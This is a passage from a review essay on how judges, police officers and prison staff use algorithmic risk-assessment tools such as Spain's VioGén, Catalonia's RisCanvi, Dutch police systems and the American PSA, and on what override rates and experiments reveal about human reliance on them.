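These judges understood the tool poorly, but they ignored it rather than trusting it too much. Pruss found that distrust of algorithms was usually a secondary reason. The tool was meant to change how often judges ordered background reports, but their habits were settled, and nearly half of them did not find the reports helpful. The commission's training had also coincided with the start of the pandemic. Four of the judges knew about risk assessment and supported it, but only one of them regularly consulted this tool.

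Pruss openly supports campaigns against this kind of technology and uses the results to argue for abolishing risk tools. The interviews don't fully support that argument, since a better-designed tool might have had more effect. The evidence of disuse is strong, at least for this instrument.

Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2024) spent 45 hours observing Dutch police staff who assess reports of online fraud, and conducted 12 interviews. Their program was called Intelligent Crime Reporting, according to Soares's (2021) early outline of the research, *Algorithmization at the Dutch National Police*. It helped with administrative work by providing structured data, which left staff more time for cases that needed careful judgement. When it advised them on the assessment itself, they ignored the advice and relied on their professional judgement.

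The researchers watched people work, so this is better evidence of reliance than interviews alone. It also shows that reliance can differ between two functions of the same program. The staff may have depended on the program more than they realised, since it still organised the information they judged. Soares and colleagues conclude that such a program has to convince its users as well as give accurate advice. Whether the staff were wrong to ignore its advice depends on how that advice compared with their own assessments.

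Someone who ignores a tool is not checking it, though disuse can look like healthy scepticism. A Pennsylvania judge who never looks at the label will not notice when it is wrong and will have little reason to ask how the points work.

### What makes people ask for explanations

People mostly started asking questions when a tool surprised them, made their work harder or seemed likely to take over their decisions. Much of what they wanted to know would not have been in the source code.

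| What prompted the questions | What people wanted | Would the code have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about police records (Sandhu and Fussey) | Less biased data | Hardly, because the bias is in the records |
| A high score for an unfamiliar person (Marciniak) | The case files behind the score | Partly, by showing which entries count |
| A missed crime or a repeated forecast (Ratcliffe and colleagues) | Better forecasts and a say in them | Partly, by showing how the program updates |
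| Extra work or delays (Pruss; Ratcliffe and colleagues) | A good reason to follow the tool | No |
| Loss of discretion (Sandhu and Fussey; Ratcliffe and colleagues; Pruss) | The final say | No |

The table can't show how common each reaction is, because six or seven interviews can establish that a reason exists but not what share of officials have it. The researchers also had different interests, and their published questions were mostly about use, benefits and concerns. An official who never mentioned source code might still have said yes to an offer to see it. Most of the fieldwork took place before 2020, and expectations may have changed since.

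Staff checked most carefully when a score surprised them. In the English force, a list of most wanted offenders included a woman whom a chief inspector did not know. The files showed that the police had arrested her and more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry, but had not charged them. The team took her off the list.

The inspector believed that the arrest had raised her score. But according to Marciniak, the program counted only offences that had led to a conviction or were still awaiting a court decision. Her record may have been out of date, or the program may not have worked quite as described. The files were enough to correct her case, but someone might have had to look at the code to find out whether other people had the same problem.

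Officers were less curious about familiar names. When someone they already considered dangerous topped the list, they took the score as confirmation, much as the Swiss officials did when results matched their own impressions.

Staff raised different concerns when algorithms led to extra work. In Pennsylvania, a background report can take 60 days or longer, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". In Philadelphia, officers grew angry listening to emergency calls they believed they were not allowed to answer. One said the project "wouldn't be so bad" if they had the staff and cars they needed. Explaining the algorithm would have done little to address that complaint, which more cars might have resolved.

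A few judges did ask about the calculation. "Show me the math," one told Pruss. Nobody else in these studies came as close to asking for a scoring rule, and these judges belonged to a group that saw a label without a score. The commission had published documents about the tool's development on its website, but these, like the English spreadsheet, seem to have made little difference to what users knew. Publishing an explanation is evidently not enough if nobody comes across it when they have a question.

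Staff can also have reason to learn how a score works when they want a different result. Marciniak cites two older studies in which offender managers used their discretion over the answers they entered to get scores that matched their own judgement, sometimes to prevent what they saw as racial bias. To do this reliably, they must have had some idea of which answers mattered, even if they had never seen the formula.

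Users' interest in an explanation may depend partly on whether anyone will ask them for one, though only two examples here suggest this. Marciniak also summarises research by Waardenburg and colleagues on police intelligence analysts, who largely abandoned automated predictions because their managers expected to hear why an area needed attention. In Eau Claire, a practitioner told Hartmann and Wenzelburger that a judge's first question about a proposed sentence was now whether anyone had done a COMPAS assessment. A lawyer can answer that without knowing how COMPAS works, whereas the analysts needed reasons that the software did not give them.

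## Records of how often officials change a tool's result

Spanish police officers reportedly keep the risk level given by VioGén, the national tool for partner violence, in about 95% of cases. This figure shows what officers did with the tool's results, so it is evidence of reliance, which interviews can rarely provide. However, it dates from 2014, and officers who checked each result carefully could keep just as many, so it does not prove critics' claim that officers approve whatever the computer produces.

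### How VioGén reaches a risk level

Police use VioGén everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer questions her, looks at police databases and other evidence, and fills in an online form. A new version in 2019 cut the form from 39 items to 35. *Guía de procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), the Interior Ministry's handbook for officers, lists items such as whether the man has used a weapon, whether he is under 24, whether the woman is foreign, and whether she thinks he could kill her.

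The program gives each risk factor a weight and adds up the weights of those present. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reports the cut-offs for the 39-item version, whose total could range from 0 to about 77. The protection levels in the table below are newer and come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), the protocol police have followed since 30 June 2025. Each level also includes the measures for the levels below it.

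| Level | Total on the 39-item form | Main police measures since 2025 | Next reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible (*no apreciado*) | up to 9.353 | none, because the level no longer exists | – |
| Low | up to 21.886 | a 24-hour contact number, safety advice, calls or visits | within 60 or 90 days |
| Medium | up to 34.715 | occasional checks at her home and workplace, company at court if needed | within 30 days |
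| High | up to 45.284 | frequent random checks on his movements, a request to prosecutors for electronic tracking | within 7 days |
| Extreme | above 45.284 | permanent protection in person | within 72 hours |

If an officer misses a factor worth 2 points and the remaining answers add up to 20.5, the woman being assessed gets safety advice and phone calls instead of the occasional police checks at home that a complete form would have given her. The cut-offs go to three decimal places, but the score depends on what a frightened person manages to say and how an officer turns it into "yes" or "no".

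The psychologist Juan José López Ossorio called it a "simple algorithm" but declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula. Even so, the cut-offs in the table come from his own 2017 doctoral thesis, and Eticas found that the statistical model was available, although the data behind it were not. By 2020, however, police were using a newer form with a second calculation for the risk of homicide, and he also declined to explain how his team had built that.

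An officer who had read López Ossorio's thesis would have learned that weighting the risk factors improved the model's accuracy by an estimated 0.02, on the same measure that gave ODARA 0.77. Counting the factors without weights would have been almost as accurate overall, though it could have changed the risk level in cases near a cut-off.

The thesis also explains how the designers chose the cut-offs, which the form does not reveal. They wanted to miss few women at risk and to place most serious cases above "medium", but also to match the number of women in each level to the resources available for protecting them. A "medium" score therefore partly reflects police capacity. Eticas goes further and concludes that the system gives only as many "extreme" scores as the police have the resources to handle. That seems too strong, because by Eticas' own figures the number of women at medium risk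 or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021, and under the 2025 protocol the cut-offs do not change as the system runs.

### Where the 95% comes from

According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), Spanish officials said that police accept the scores about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch reported the same percentage in 2020 and attributed it to a 2014 study. Eticas gives its source as Jorge Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. Officials seem more likely to have been repeating a well-known old number than describing a rate that had hardly changed in a decade, because the form had changed so much in that time.

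*La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a ministry book by people who designed the system, describes those changes. The first form, from 2007, had 20 items, four of them with free-text answers. It had gone through five updates by 2010, and a thorough revision began in 2014, the year of the thesis. So the officers behind the 95% figure were using a form that the police have since replaced more than once.

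Eticas nevertheless relies heavily on the figure to argue that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and defer to the system instead of using their own judgement. Eticas calls VioGén an automated system in practice, with minimal and inconsistent human supervision, and wants the law to require independent audits of such systems.

At one point, Eticas also writes that 95% of *officers* decided not to change the score, which isn't the same as officers keeping it in 95% of *cases*. A single national percentage doesn't show how the changes are spread among officers. Every officer might change one result in twenty, which would give each woman some chance of a correction, or a few officers might make nearly all the changes, in which case most women would deal with an officer who never makes any.

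VioGén's designers wrote in their 2020 handbook that the police estimate does not rest on the algorithm alone, because officers can correct the result when they have information that justifies it. Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who advises on the system, told The New York Times that VioGén provides impartial information. He gave the example of a young, inexperienced officer who sees a woman attacked late at night. If the tool estimates risk better than such an officer would, a high rate of agreement with it is partly what the designers wanted.

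Susana Pavlou, who co-authored a European Union report that covered VioGén, told the newspaper that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. She and Pueyo could both be right, because a tool can improve the average decision while making officers less likely to notice the cases it gets wrong.

### Why agreement does not prove complacency

To judge whether officers check too little, one needs to know how often the tool was wrong. Suppose a tool gives the wrong risk level in 10% of cases, meaning a level it would not have given with complete and accurate information. (A low rating is not necessarily wrong in this sense if the woman is later attacked, because some attacks will happen in any group whose risk is above zero.) Three officers each handle 1,000 cases, and the tool's level is wrong in 100 of each officer's cases.

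| Officer | Results changed | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Wrong results at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half the errors | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Changes 5% at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Never changes anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose two officers each agree with a tool 95% of the time, and a third never changes its results. The first officer's changes halve the errors, while the second's do more damage than the third officer does by never intervening. An outsider who saw only the agreement rates could not tell the first two apart, and might even prefer the second to the third.

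VioGén's rules make the figure still harder to interpret, because both the handbook and the 2025 protocol let officers raise the risk level but not lower it. Suppose half of the 100 wrong results are too low and half are too high. An officer who spotted every error could correct only the 50 that were too low, and would leave the tool's result unchanged in the other 95% of cases.

A perfect officer might agree with the tool more often than that. González Álvarez and colleagues explain that the designers wanted the first form to catch as many women at risk as possible, even if it also flagged some who were not. If the form works as intended, most of its errors should be ratings that are too high. If 80 errors were too high and 20 too low, the perfect officer would change 2% of results, and critics could still object to the 98% agreement.

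Under the Ministerio del Interior protocol, officers may raise a risk level only if they have signs of danger that the form's indicators do not cover. An officer who thinks the program gives too few points for weapons has no grounds for an override, because the form already covers weapons. It would help such an officer to know exactly what each item covers, but seeing the code would add little.

Some corrections never show up as overrides. The protocol allows officers to complete the form as often as necessary within 72 hours, before they send the case file to the judge, and only the last version goes into the file. An officer who gets a surprisingly low result, calls the woman back and learns about a knife can change the answer. Such checking is desirable, but it would count as agreement with the final result. An officer who wants a higher level for no good reason could change answers in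 the same way.

Raising a woman's risk level also creates work, because the protective measures are compulsory. An officer who moves her from low to medium commits colleagues to checks at her home. A police union told The New York Times that officers in many provinces are overwhelmed, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. An officer may believe that a woman is in more danger than the score indicates and still leave it unchanged because nobody is free to protect her. That would be a serious failure, but the cause would be a shortage of staff rather than too much trust in the algorithm.

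Changes in workload could have provided better evidence of complacency. Eticas, citing a 2020 article by Estévez Mendoza, says officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. If the tool's error rate stayed the same while overrides fell, officers were presumably missing more errors. But they may also have overridden the tool less to avoid creating more work. Eticas acknowledges it has no data on how workload affected women's protection.

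The rule against lowering scores also may not have applied when Zurita Bayona collected the data, and officers may not always have followed it. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman, who was 26, went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her. The New York Times reports that VioGén put her at negligible risk. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing that score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Her family won a case against the state in 2020.

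del Pozo Pérez (2023) discusses a judgment of September 2020 that appears to concern the same case, but her account of the score is different. The algorithm had rated the risk as low, and the officers, without making further inquiries, recorded it as negligible. If this is right, the result that the judge cited was an override, and the algorithm had been slightly closer to the truth than the police. Public discussion of VioGén mostly treats human changes as a safeguard. This one made matters worse, and an override rate would have counted it as a sign of independent judgement.

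### What happened to women with low scores

Outcome figures can help show how much there was for officers to correct. According to Interior Ministry figures reported by The New York Times in 2024, about 8% of women whom VioGén had rated at negligible risk reported being harmed again, as did 14% of those rated at low risk. Spain had 92,000 active cases at the time, and 83% of them had scores that indicated little risk.

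These figures show that the two levels were in the right order, but their names were misleading, since 14% is about one woman in seven. The ministry's figure for repeat attacks in all gender violence cases is about 15%, so if the two percentages count the same thing, "low" risk was close to average. An officer would have been wrong to find a "low" rating reassuring, as with the lowest ODARA score.

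Judging the tool by homicides is much harder. The New York Times reviewed reports published by a Spanish judicial agency between 2010 and 2022 and found risk scores for 98 women who were later killed by a partner or former partner. VioGén had rated 55 of them as negligible or low risk. The ministry replied that some homicides happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It declined to disclose the scores of all 247 women killed since 2007 after an assessment, so outsiders cannot check whether the 98 are typical.

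Eticas's audit found that of 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 after going to the police, 55 had received protection and 71 (56%) had not. The newspaper reported almost the same share of women with low scores. But Eticas had no access to the scores and inferred them from protection orders, which also depend on judges, so its percentage does not independently confirm how the algorithm rated these women.

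The scores could still be useful even if 55 of 98 is representative. In 2021, about 87% of active cases were in the two lowest levels and 13% in the three higher ones. If the higher levels account for the other 43 killings, a woman in them was about five times as likely to be killed as a woman in the lower levels, despite having more protection. Most victims still come from the lower levels because far more women are in them. The comparison is rough because the shares changed from year to year.

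Officers could hardly solve the problem by overriding the tool more often. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues give the numbers in a research poster. On average, about 16 women a year were killed after making a report. At best, the additional homicide scale might flag 13 of them as cases of "special relevance". But in the first nine months of 2024, an average of 10,956 cases a month were in that category. At most about one flagged case in 840 would therefore end in a killing within a year, so an officer could work with flagged cases for an entire career without seeing such a death.

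Many of VioGén's known failures began with the answers that victims gave the police. One woman, Luz, told the newspaper that she had repeatedly received low scores because she was too ashamed and afraid to tell the police everything, and she knew some of the officers personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. Lobna Hemid was tired and wanted to get home when police near Madrid questioned her in 2022. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said that nobody interviewed them. VioGén rated her as low risk, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

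Eticas found similar problems when it interviewed 31 women who had been through the system. More than 80% described difficulties with the form. One had an anxiety attack while answering and had to go to hospital. The women came from a network of survivors, so they may not be typical. Still, their accounts suggest that careful questioning could prevent more errors than closely checking the total.

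Low scores also influence people who never see the form. After Hemid obtained a restraining order, her husband moved close to her home and continued to threaten her. Her brother-in-law said that when he asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer told him the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". The 95% figure covers only the officer's decision to keep or change the level, not the decisions of people who rely on that level later, usually with less information about the woman.

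### The 2025 protocol

The Interior Ministry abolished the "negligible" level in 2025, leaving four levels: low, medium, high and extreme. The ministry said there was an apparent mismatch between the label, which meant "no risk detected", and later events, which included some serious assaults. It describes the new "low" level as the risk expected for an average woman in a specific population of victims, taking some additional risk factors into account. "Low" is an odd name for an average risk, but the protocol does require officers to tell each woman her level, the main factors behind it, and the dangers she may face.

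Officers' formal authority remains much as it was. They make the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, and can still only raise the risk level. The protocol also states that VioGén does not use machine learning. These statements answer some of the criticism that the system is automated. However, the dispute was over how often officers used their accepted right to disagree, and the protocol contains no figures on that.

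The change in levels will probably lower the override rate, even if officers check as carefully as before. Under the old system, an officer who was slightly worried could move a woman from negligible to low, which mostly meant more frequent contact. About 45% of active cases in 2021 were at the negligible level, so officers had many chances to do this. That option has gone, and the smallest possible override is now from low to medium, which brings compulsory police checks.

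Another change, in 2019, could have had a similar effect. The homicide scale automatically raises some women's risk level from negligible, low or medium when it detects signs of lethal danger. An alert officer would presumably have raised the level by hand in these cases, so officers could now make fewer changes without having become less alert. A new agreement rate of 97% would therefore not show that officers had grown more complacent since 2014.

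Knowing the reasons for each decision would be more useful. Eticas recommends that officers justify every score in writing, even when they leave it unchanged. This would take time that many of them don't have, and some would probably paste the same sentence every time. But even a sample of honest explanations could show whether officers had considered the case or only the label. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggested to The New York Times that people should state their own decision before they see the computer's. That would show how often officers and VioGén reach the same level independently, which is needed to judge whether agreement reflects deference.

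### Basque and Catalan tools

The Basque police use a simpler instrument, the EPV-R, and judges receive the results. Its 20 items are worth 48 points in total, so they cannot all carry the same whole number of points. An official could still add up the score on paper in a minute or two, which makes the EPV-R closer than VioGén to the simple tools that Swiss officials said they found easy to follow.

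The two tools also try to predict different things. The EPV-R is meant to predict serious violence against a partner, while VioGén's main calculation estimates the risk of any new violence. An officer who expects more threats but no severe attack could, without contradiction, accept a low EPV-R result and object to a low VioGén result. Different override rates would then be weak evidence of which police force was more careful.

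In both systems the result also reaches the courts. VioGén's report to judges and prosecutors lists the answer to every indicator and the final risk level, so a judge who suspects a mistake can look for it. In González Escarraman's case, the judge could have checked the police's assessment but instead used the risk level as a reason to refuse protection. A complete record of reliance on these tools would include how both officers and judges use the scores.

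Catalonia's RisCanvi is a more distant comparison, because prison staff use it to assess people in custody. Researchers have tested how its users respond to its predictions in an experiment, but they may behave differently at work. Prison staff can usually observe someone for longer than a police officer who meets a victim on the night of an attack, so they should know more that a form leaves out. If they changed results no more often than Spanish police do, that would be somewhat stronger evidence of deference, provided they were free to change them in both directions and the tool was wrong about as often.

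## Experiments with police officers, lawyers and other justice professionals

Some American police officers and lawyers who said they distrusted an algorithm still moved their forecasts towards its advice. Override records rarely show this influence, because nobody writes down what an official would have decided without the tool. In an experiment, researchers can ask for that decision first, then show the advice and measure any change. However, nobody's freedom depends on the answers, and participants usually know much less about a case than they would at work.

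### How far people moved towards the advice

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law enforcement or the law. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% paralegals and 29% from law enforcement. These groups overlap because some people had changed jobs. Only 2.8%, or about 29 people, were judges.

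Respondents read short profiles of eight defendants from Florida court records, with details such as age, charge and number of earlier convictions. They estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another felony within two years, then saw a second estimate and could change their own. The researchers randomly attributed the second estimate to an algorithm, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or a survey of 286 people like the respondent. The estimate was the same whatever the source, so any difference in how respondents treated it came from the description of the source.

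The main measure was weight of advice, the share of the distance between a first estimate and the advice that a person moves after seeing it. Suppose an officer puts a defendant's risk at 30% and the advice is 60%. If the officer then answers 42%, they have moved 12 of the 30 points, so the weight is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4. Staying at 30% would give a weight of 0, and moving all the way to 60% would give 1. (The formula counts the size of a change but not its direction, so an officer who reacted by dropping to 18% would also score 0.4. Presumably few people do that.)

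Participants gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. If the 6% means 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1, as seems likely, then someone whose first estimate was 20 points away from the advice would have moved 1.2 points further toward the algorithm's advice than toward the judge's. On the study's other measure, final forecasts were similarly about 1 point closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, but this difference was not statistically significant.

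Most respondents (79%) gave the advice less than half weight, whatever its source. Whether that was too little depends on how good the advice was. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best way to combine their forecasts is to average them, giving each a weight of 0.5. Someone who regularly gives advice less weight than that is in effect assuming that they are the better forecaster. The study measured how much the advice influenced respondents but not whether it made them more accurate, so it can't show whether they were right to give it so little weight.

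Professional experience made little difference. In an earlier experiment with a national sample, 72% of participants gave advice less than half weight, and the algorithm had the same 6% lead over the judge. Police, paralegals and lawyers did not differ detectably from one another. There were too few judges to analyse separately.

### What they wrote about it

Kennedy and colleagues also asked respondents to explain in writing why they trusted or distrusted the advice, and some answers didn't match how the respondents had used it. One person distrusted the algorithm because "I have no idea what it's calculating", yet gave its forecasts 4.5% more weight than other sources of advice got. Another thought algorithms weren't very reliable for human behaviour but changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Conversely, two people who wrote that they had mostly or completely trusted the algorithm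 gave it 10% less weight than average, and one who wrote "Algorithms are good" gave it none.

These examples show that what people say about an algorithm can differ from how much they rely on it. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected them and did not report how closely people's comments matched the weight they gave the algorithm across the whole sample. Some of the examples are also less contradictory than they look. People can reasonably move their own forecast partway towards that of an algorithm they don't fully trust, just as an officer who doubts an informant may still become somewhat more suspicious after a tip. It is harder to justify adopting every forecast, as one respondent did.

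People were sceptical about human advice too. A lawyer with almost 40 years' experience dismissed the experienced judge's view by mentioning a local judge "who was in diapers when I passed the bar". Overall, participants' comments on the algorithm were slightly more positive than those on the judge or the survey.

Those who wanted to know more about the algorithm did not necessarily want to know about its programming. One asked where the tool's weights came from: "What data base? How did they create it?" The few who said they trusted the algorithm mostly thought it was accurate, although the researchers had deliberately avoided any wording that might indicate its past accuracy. They told respondents only that computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had developed it from thousands of past records. One respondent preferred it to their own "100% subjective" answers because "The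 algorithm, I assume, is reasonably objective," though that judgment should rest on a validation study.

Kennedy and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that most legal professionals they interviewed before the survey did not recognise tools common in their own work as algorithms or AI. This could explain part of the gap between stated trust and reliance. A probation officer might fill in a scored form every week, follow its result, and still sincerely say they would never trust an algorithm. The officer would also have no reason to ask for the code, because they see the tool as just a form. Swiss officials who wanted transparency for complex algorithms but were relaxed about their own tools may have been making a similar distinction.

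### Search warrants and sentences

The same respondents also had to imagine being a judge whom investigators had asked for a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. An anonymous informant, an eyewitness or a facial recognition program had identified the suspect with 75% certainty. Support for the warrant was about 5% higher with the program than with the informant, and almost the same with the program as with the eyewitness. Some people who voiced doubts, including one who wrote that the data "can be biased on race", still said they would probably issue the warrant.

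Respondents were less influenced by an algorithm that recommended a sentence. In the case they were given, a defendant had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine, the guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, and the adviser recommended 2. Respondents chose sentences closer to 2 years when the adviser was a prosecutor or a probation officer than when it was an algorithm or a judge. The algorithm and the judge had about the same influence. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that leniency may be more convincing from a prosecutor, who would normally want a longer sentence. Respondents may also have seen the sentence as a moral judgment rather than a forecast that later events could prove right or wrong.

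At the end, the researchers asked everyone about the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing. The comments were more negative than positive, although earlier comments on the algorithm's forecasts had compared well with those on human advice. Stated trust therefore depends on the question, and officials may express more distrust when asked about "algorithms in criminal justice" than when asked about the result in front of them.

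### Dutch officers and unexpected advice

Explaining an algorithm's advice did little to reassure police officers in the Netherlands. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to choose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

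The experiment had a two-by-two design. The system recommended either the place that officers were likely to favour or the other one, with or without a short explanation. After the cash machine robbery, for instance, officers would expect the robbers to leave by the motorway. The explanation for recommending the place near the motorway was that robbery suspects often flee that way, while the explanation for the other place was that it would stop them from escaping into the neighbouring town. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

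| Average trust (1 to 7) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that fitted officers' expectations | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice that went against them | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice more when it fitted their professional judgment, but even unexpected advice without an explanation scored above 4, the middle of the scale. Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought therefore overstates this result.

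The explanations had no statistically significant effect. In the table, they seem to help a little when the advice was unexpected and not at all when it was expected. This would make sense, since people tend to want reasons for a surprising result, but the study was too small to establish it. The estimate is compatible with explanations raising trust by up to 0.4 points, about as much as when the advice matched the officer's expectations. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from these explanations, but not a small, useful one.

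In this study, officers who reported more trust did follow the advice more often, though the link was weak. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by about 28%, so an officer who would otherwise have followed it 60% of the time would do so about 66% of the time. Trust and behavior may have been linked because the trust questions were about one specific recommendation.

It's harder to tell how much the system influenced the officers. An officer who went to the motorway after the system recommended it may have been going there anyway. The researchers included a group that received no advice, but left it out of the published analysis because it did not test any of their hypotheses. They also used interviews with other officers to predict which place participants would favour, instead of asking each participant to choose before seeing the recommendation. The results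 are therefore good evidence that officers prefer advice that matches their own judgement, as Swiss officials said they did when describing their reliance on gut feeling, but weaker evidence of how often advice changes a decision.

### Longer explanations

A one-sentence explanation may be too little to persuade an experienced officer. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested much more detailed explanations on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. They recruited retired officers because serving ones hesitated to take part amid discussions about the EU's AI Act.

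In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose which of several places on a map the police should patrol. An AI assistant then made its own choice, and participants could keep or change theirs. Some participants saw only the assistant's choice, while others also saw an explanation as text, a visual display or both. The text version gave how much each factor contributed to the choice, the system's confidence in it, and a similar case from police records.

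The researchers set the assistant to be right in four of the eight rounds and the notes to point to the right place in five. The officers were right in four rounds on average, and the members of the public in three. An officer could have done just as well by accepting all the assistant's choices, and slightly better by always following the notes. None of the explanations made either group better at telling good advice from bad. The exercise was artificial, though, because the researchers decided the answers in advance, whereas nobody can know which patrol area is "right" in real life.

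The officers who saw text and visuals together reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others. But the 12 participants were split into four groups of about three, so one very trusting person could have produced the whole difference. Among the 180 members of the public, the type of explanation made no detectable difference to trust. They rated the visual and combined versions as more useful than no explanation, even though these didn't improve their decisions.

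Explanations can discourage checking. Twelve of the members of the public reported that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the assistant's answer because checking it was too much effort. Some of the officers had objections that no explanation could address. One thought that using AI for predictive policing was "fundamentally wrong". Half the participants in the officer study wrote that they had followed their own reasoning first and looked at the assistant's recommendation afterwards.

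### Prison staff and RisCanvi

RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, is much closer to a scored checklist than the more elaborate mock AI systems used in both Dutch experiments. Staff complete 43 items about a prisoner, and the part that predicts violent reoffending uses 23 of them, with whole-number weights that a group of experts chose. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, kept the same items but replaced the experts' weights with ones from a regression. This raised the tool's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.76, on the same measure on which ODARA scored 0.77.

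The participants included 29 people with relevant expertise (25 professionals and 4 criminology students). Another 14 professionals took part in a later round. The researchers compared them with 25 data scientists and 541 people recruited online. Everyone estimated the risk that each of 11 people would commit a new violent offence after release. All but a control group then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.

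The justice professionals revised their estimates in 37% of cases, compared with about 26% for the online participants and 13% for the data scientists. This is surprising if professional experience makes people stick to their own judgment. The professionals may have revised more often because they already knew RisCanvi. In follow-up discussions, some turned out to believe that the algorithm was exactly the one they used at work, although they had clearly been told otherwise in the introduction.

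The mistake is understandable, because the items were the same and only their weights had changed. The new weights were somewhat better, but the professionals would presumably have been just as likely to miss a change for the worse.

The accuracy of the experts and data scientists together rose from 0.64 to 0.71 when they revised their estimates after seeing the algorithm's. The algorithm alone scored about 0.75 on these cases. Three of the 11 people had reoffended and eight had not, so this measure is based on only 3 × 8 = 24 pairs. A gain of 0.07 means ordering fewer than two more pairs correctly, and a different set of 11 cases could easily have given another result.

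After the experiment, most groups that had seen the algorithm's estimates said they wanted less automation than they had wanted before, even though participants had moved towards those estimates and generally become more accurate. Stated attitudes can also differ from reliance in this way, which isn't necessarily irrational. Portela and colleagues suggest that seeing the algorithm disagree with them may have convinced people that it needed close supervision. About half of those with expertise wanted a system that proposes one answer and lets the expert choose another, which is roughly how most of the tools in this field already work.

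The discussions also suggest that professionals use RisCanvi differently at work than in the experiment. Some said that they "compensate" for a high answer on one item with a lower answer on another, so that the final score matches what they think the person deserves. This was not possible in the experiment, where the answers were fixed and participants who disagreed could only reject the result. As with VioGén, such changes would not count as overrides. The psychologists in the discussions worried that judges might disregard their reports in favour of the tool's result.

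### Hypothetical cases and real courts

Low stakes could bias these experiments in either direction. Survey respondents lose nothing by following an algorithm's score, whereas a judge who releases a dangerous defendant may be criticized in the press. That risk could make the judge more reluctant to rely on a score, or more willing to follow a high one. Officials at work can usually consult interviews, files and colleagues, which should reduce a score's influence, but having 30 other cases waiting could increase it. The weight respondents gave to advice about a defendant described in a few lines is therefore a poor estimate of a score's influence in a courtroom.

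The scarcity of judges in these experiments is a more serious gap, because judges often make the final decision. Kennedy and colleagues cite a poll of 369 judges, 65% of whom thought AI was useful against bias but should never completely replace a judge's discretion. This poll, too, measured stated trust. The best evidence on what judges do comes from a field experiment with the PSA, the American pretrial tool.

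*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes this as the first randomised trial of such a tool in real courts. The sample was 1,891, and judges who received the PSA's recommendations followed them about 70% of the time. On its own, this figure is as hard to interpret as the 95% from Spain, but the trial also had a control group in which judges decided without the PSA. Error rates in the two groups did not differ significantly, so the recommendations either changed few decisions or changed them for the better about as often as for the worse.

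Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually learning to let the tool decide. American judges often depart from a tool's advice, but they may do so without checking it. The review also describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm and some worse. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

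Survey participants are also certain to see the advice, whereas a busy professional may never open the program. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicts sentences. They describe the field experiment as "a failure" in some regards and argue that such technology may change legal work more slowly than many people think. The Pennsylvania judges who ignored their sentencing tool would fit that argument.

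These experiments compared professionals who received an explanation with those who didn't. None tested whether participants could explain or predict a tool's result before measuring how far they followed it, so some may have received an explanation without understanding it. The weak effects of explanations therefore don't show whether officials who understood a tool would catch more of its errors.

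A British study may soon add evidence on how investigators use such advice. The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, a project page current in August 2026, invites professionals to take a ten-minute survey. The researchers want at least 120 responses, with about 24 people in each experimental condition. If each person gives one answer, groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) or more. The effect of agreeable advice on Dutch officers' trust was about 0.3 standard deviations, so the British study could easily miss an effect that size.

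## Experiments that compare simple and complex algorithms

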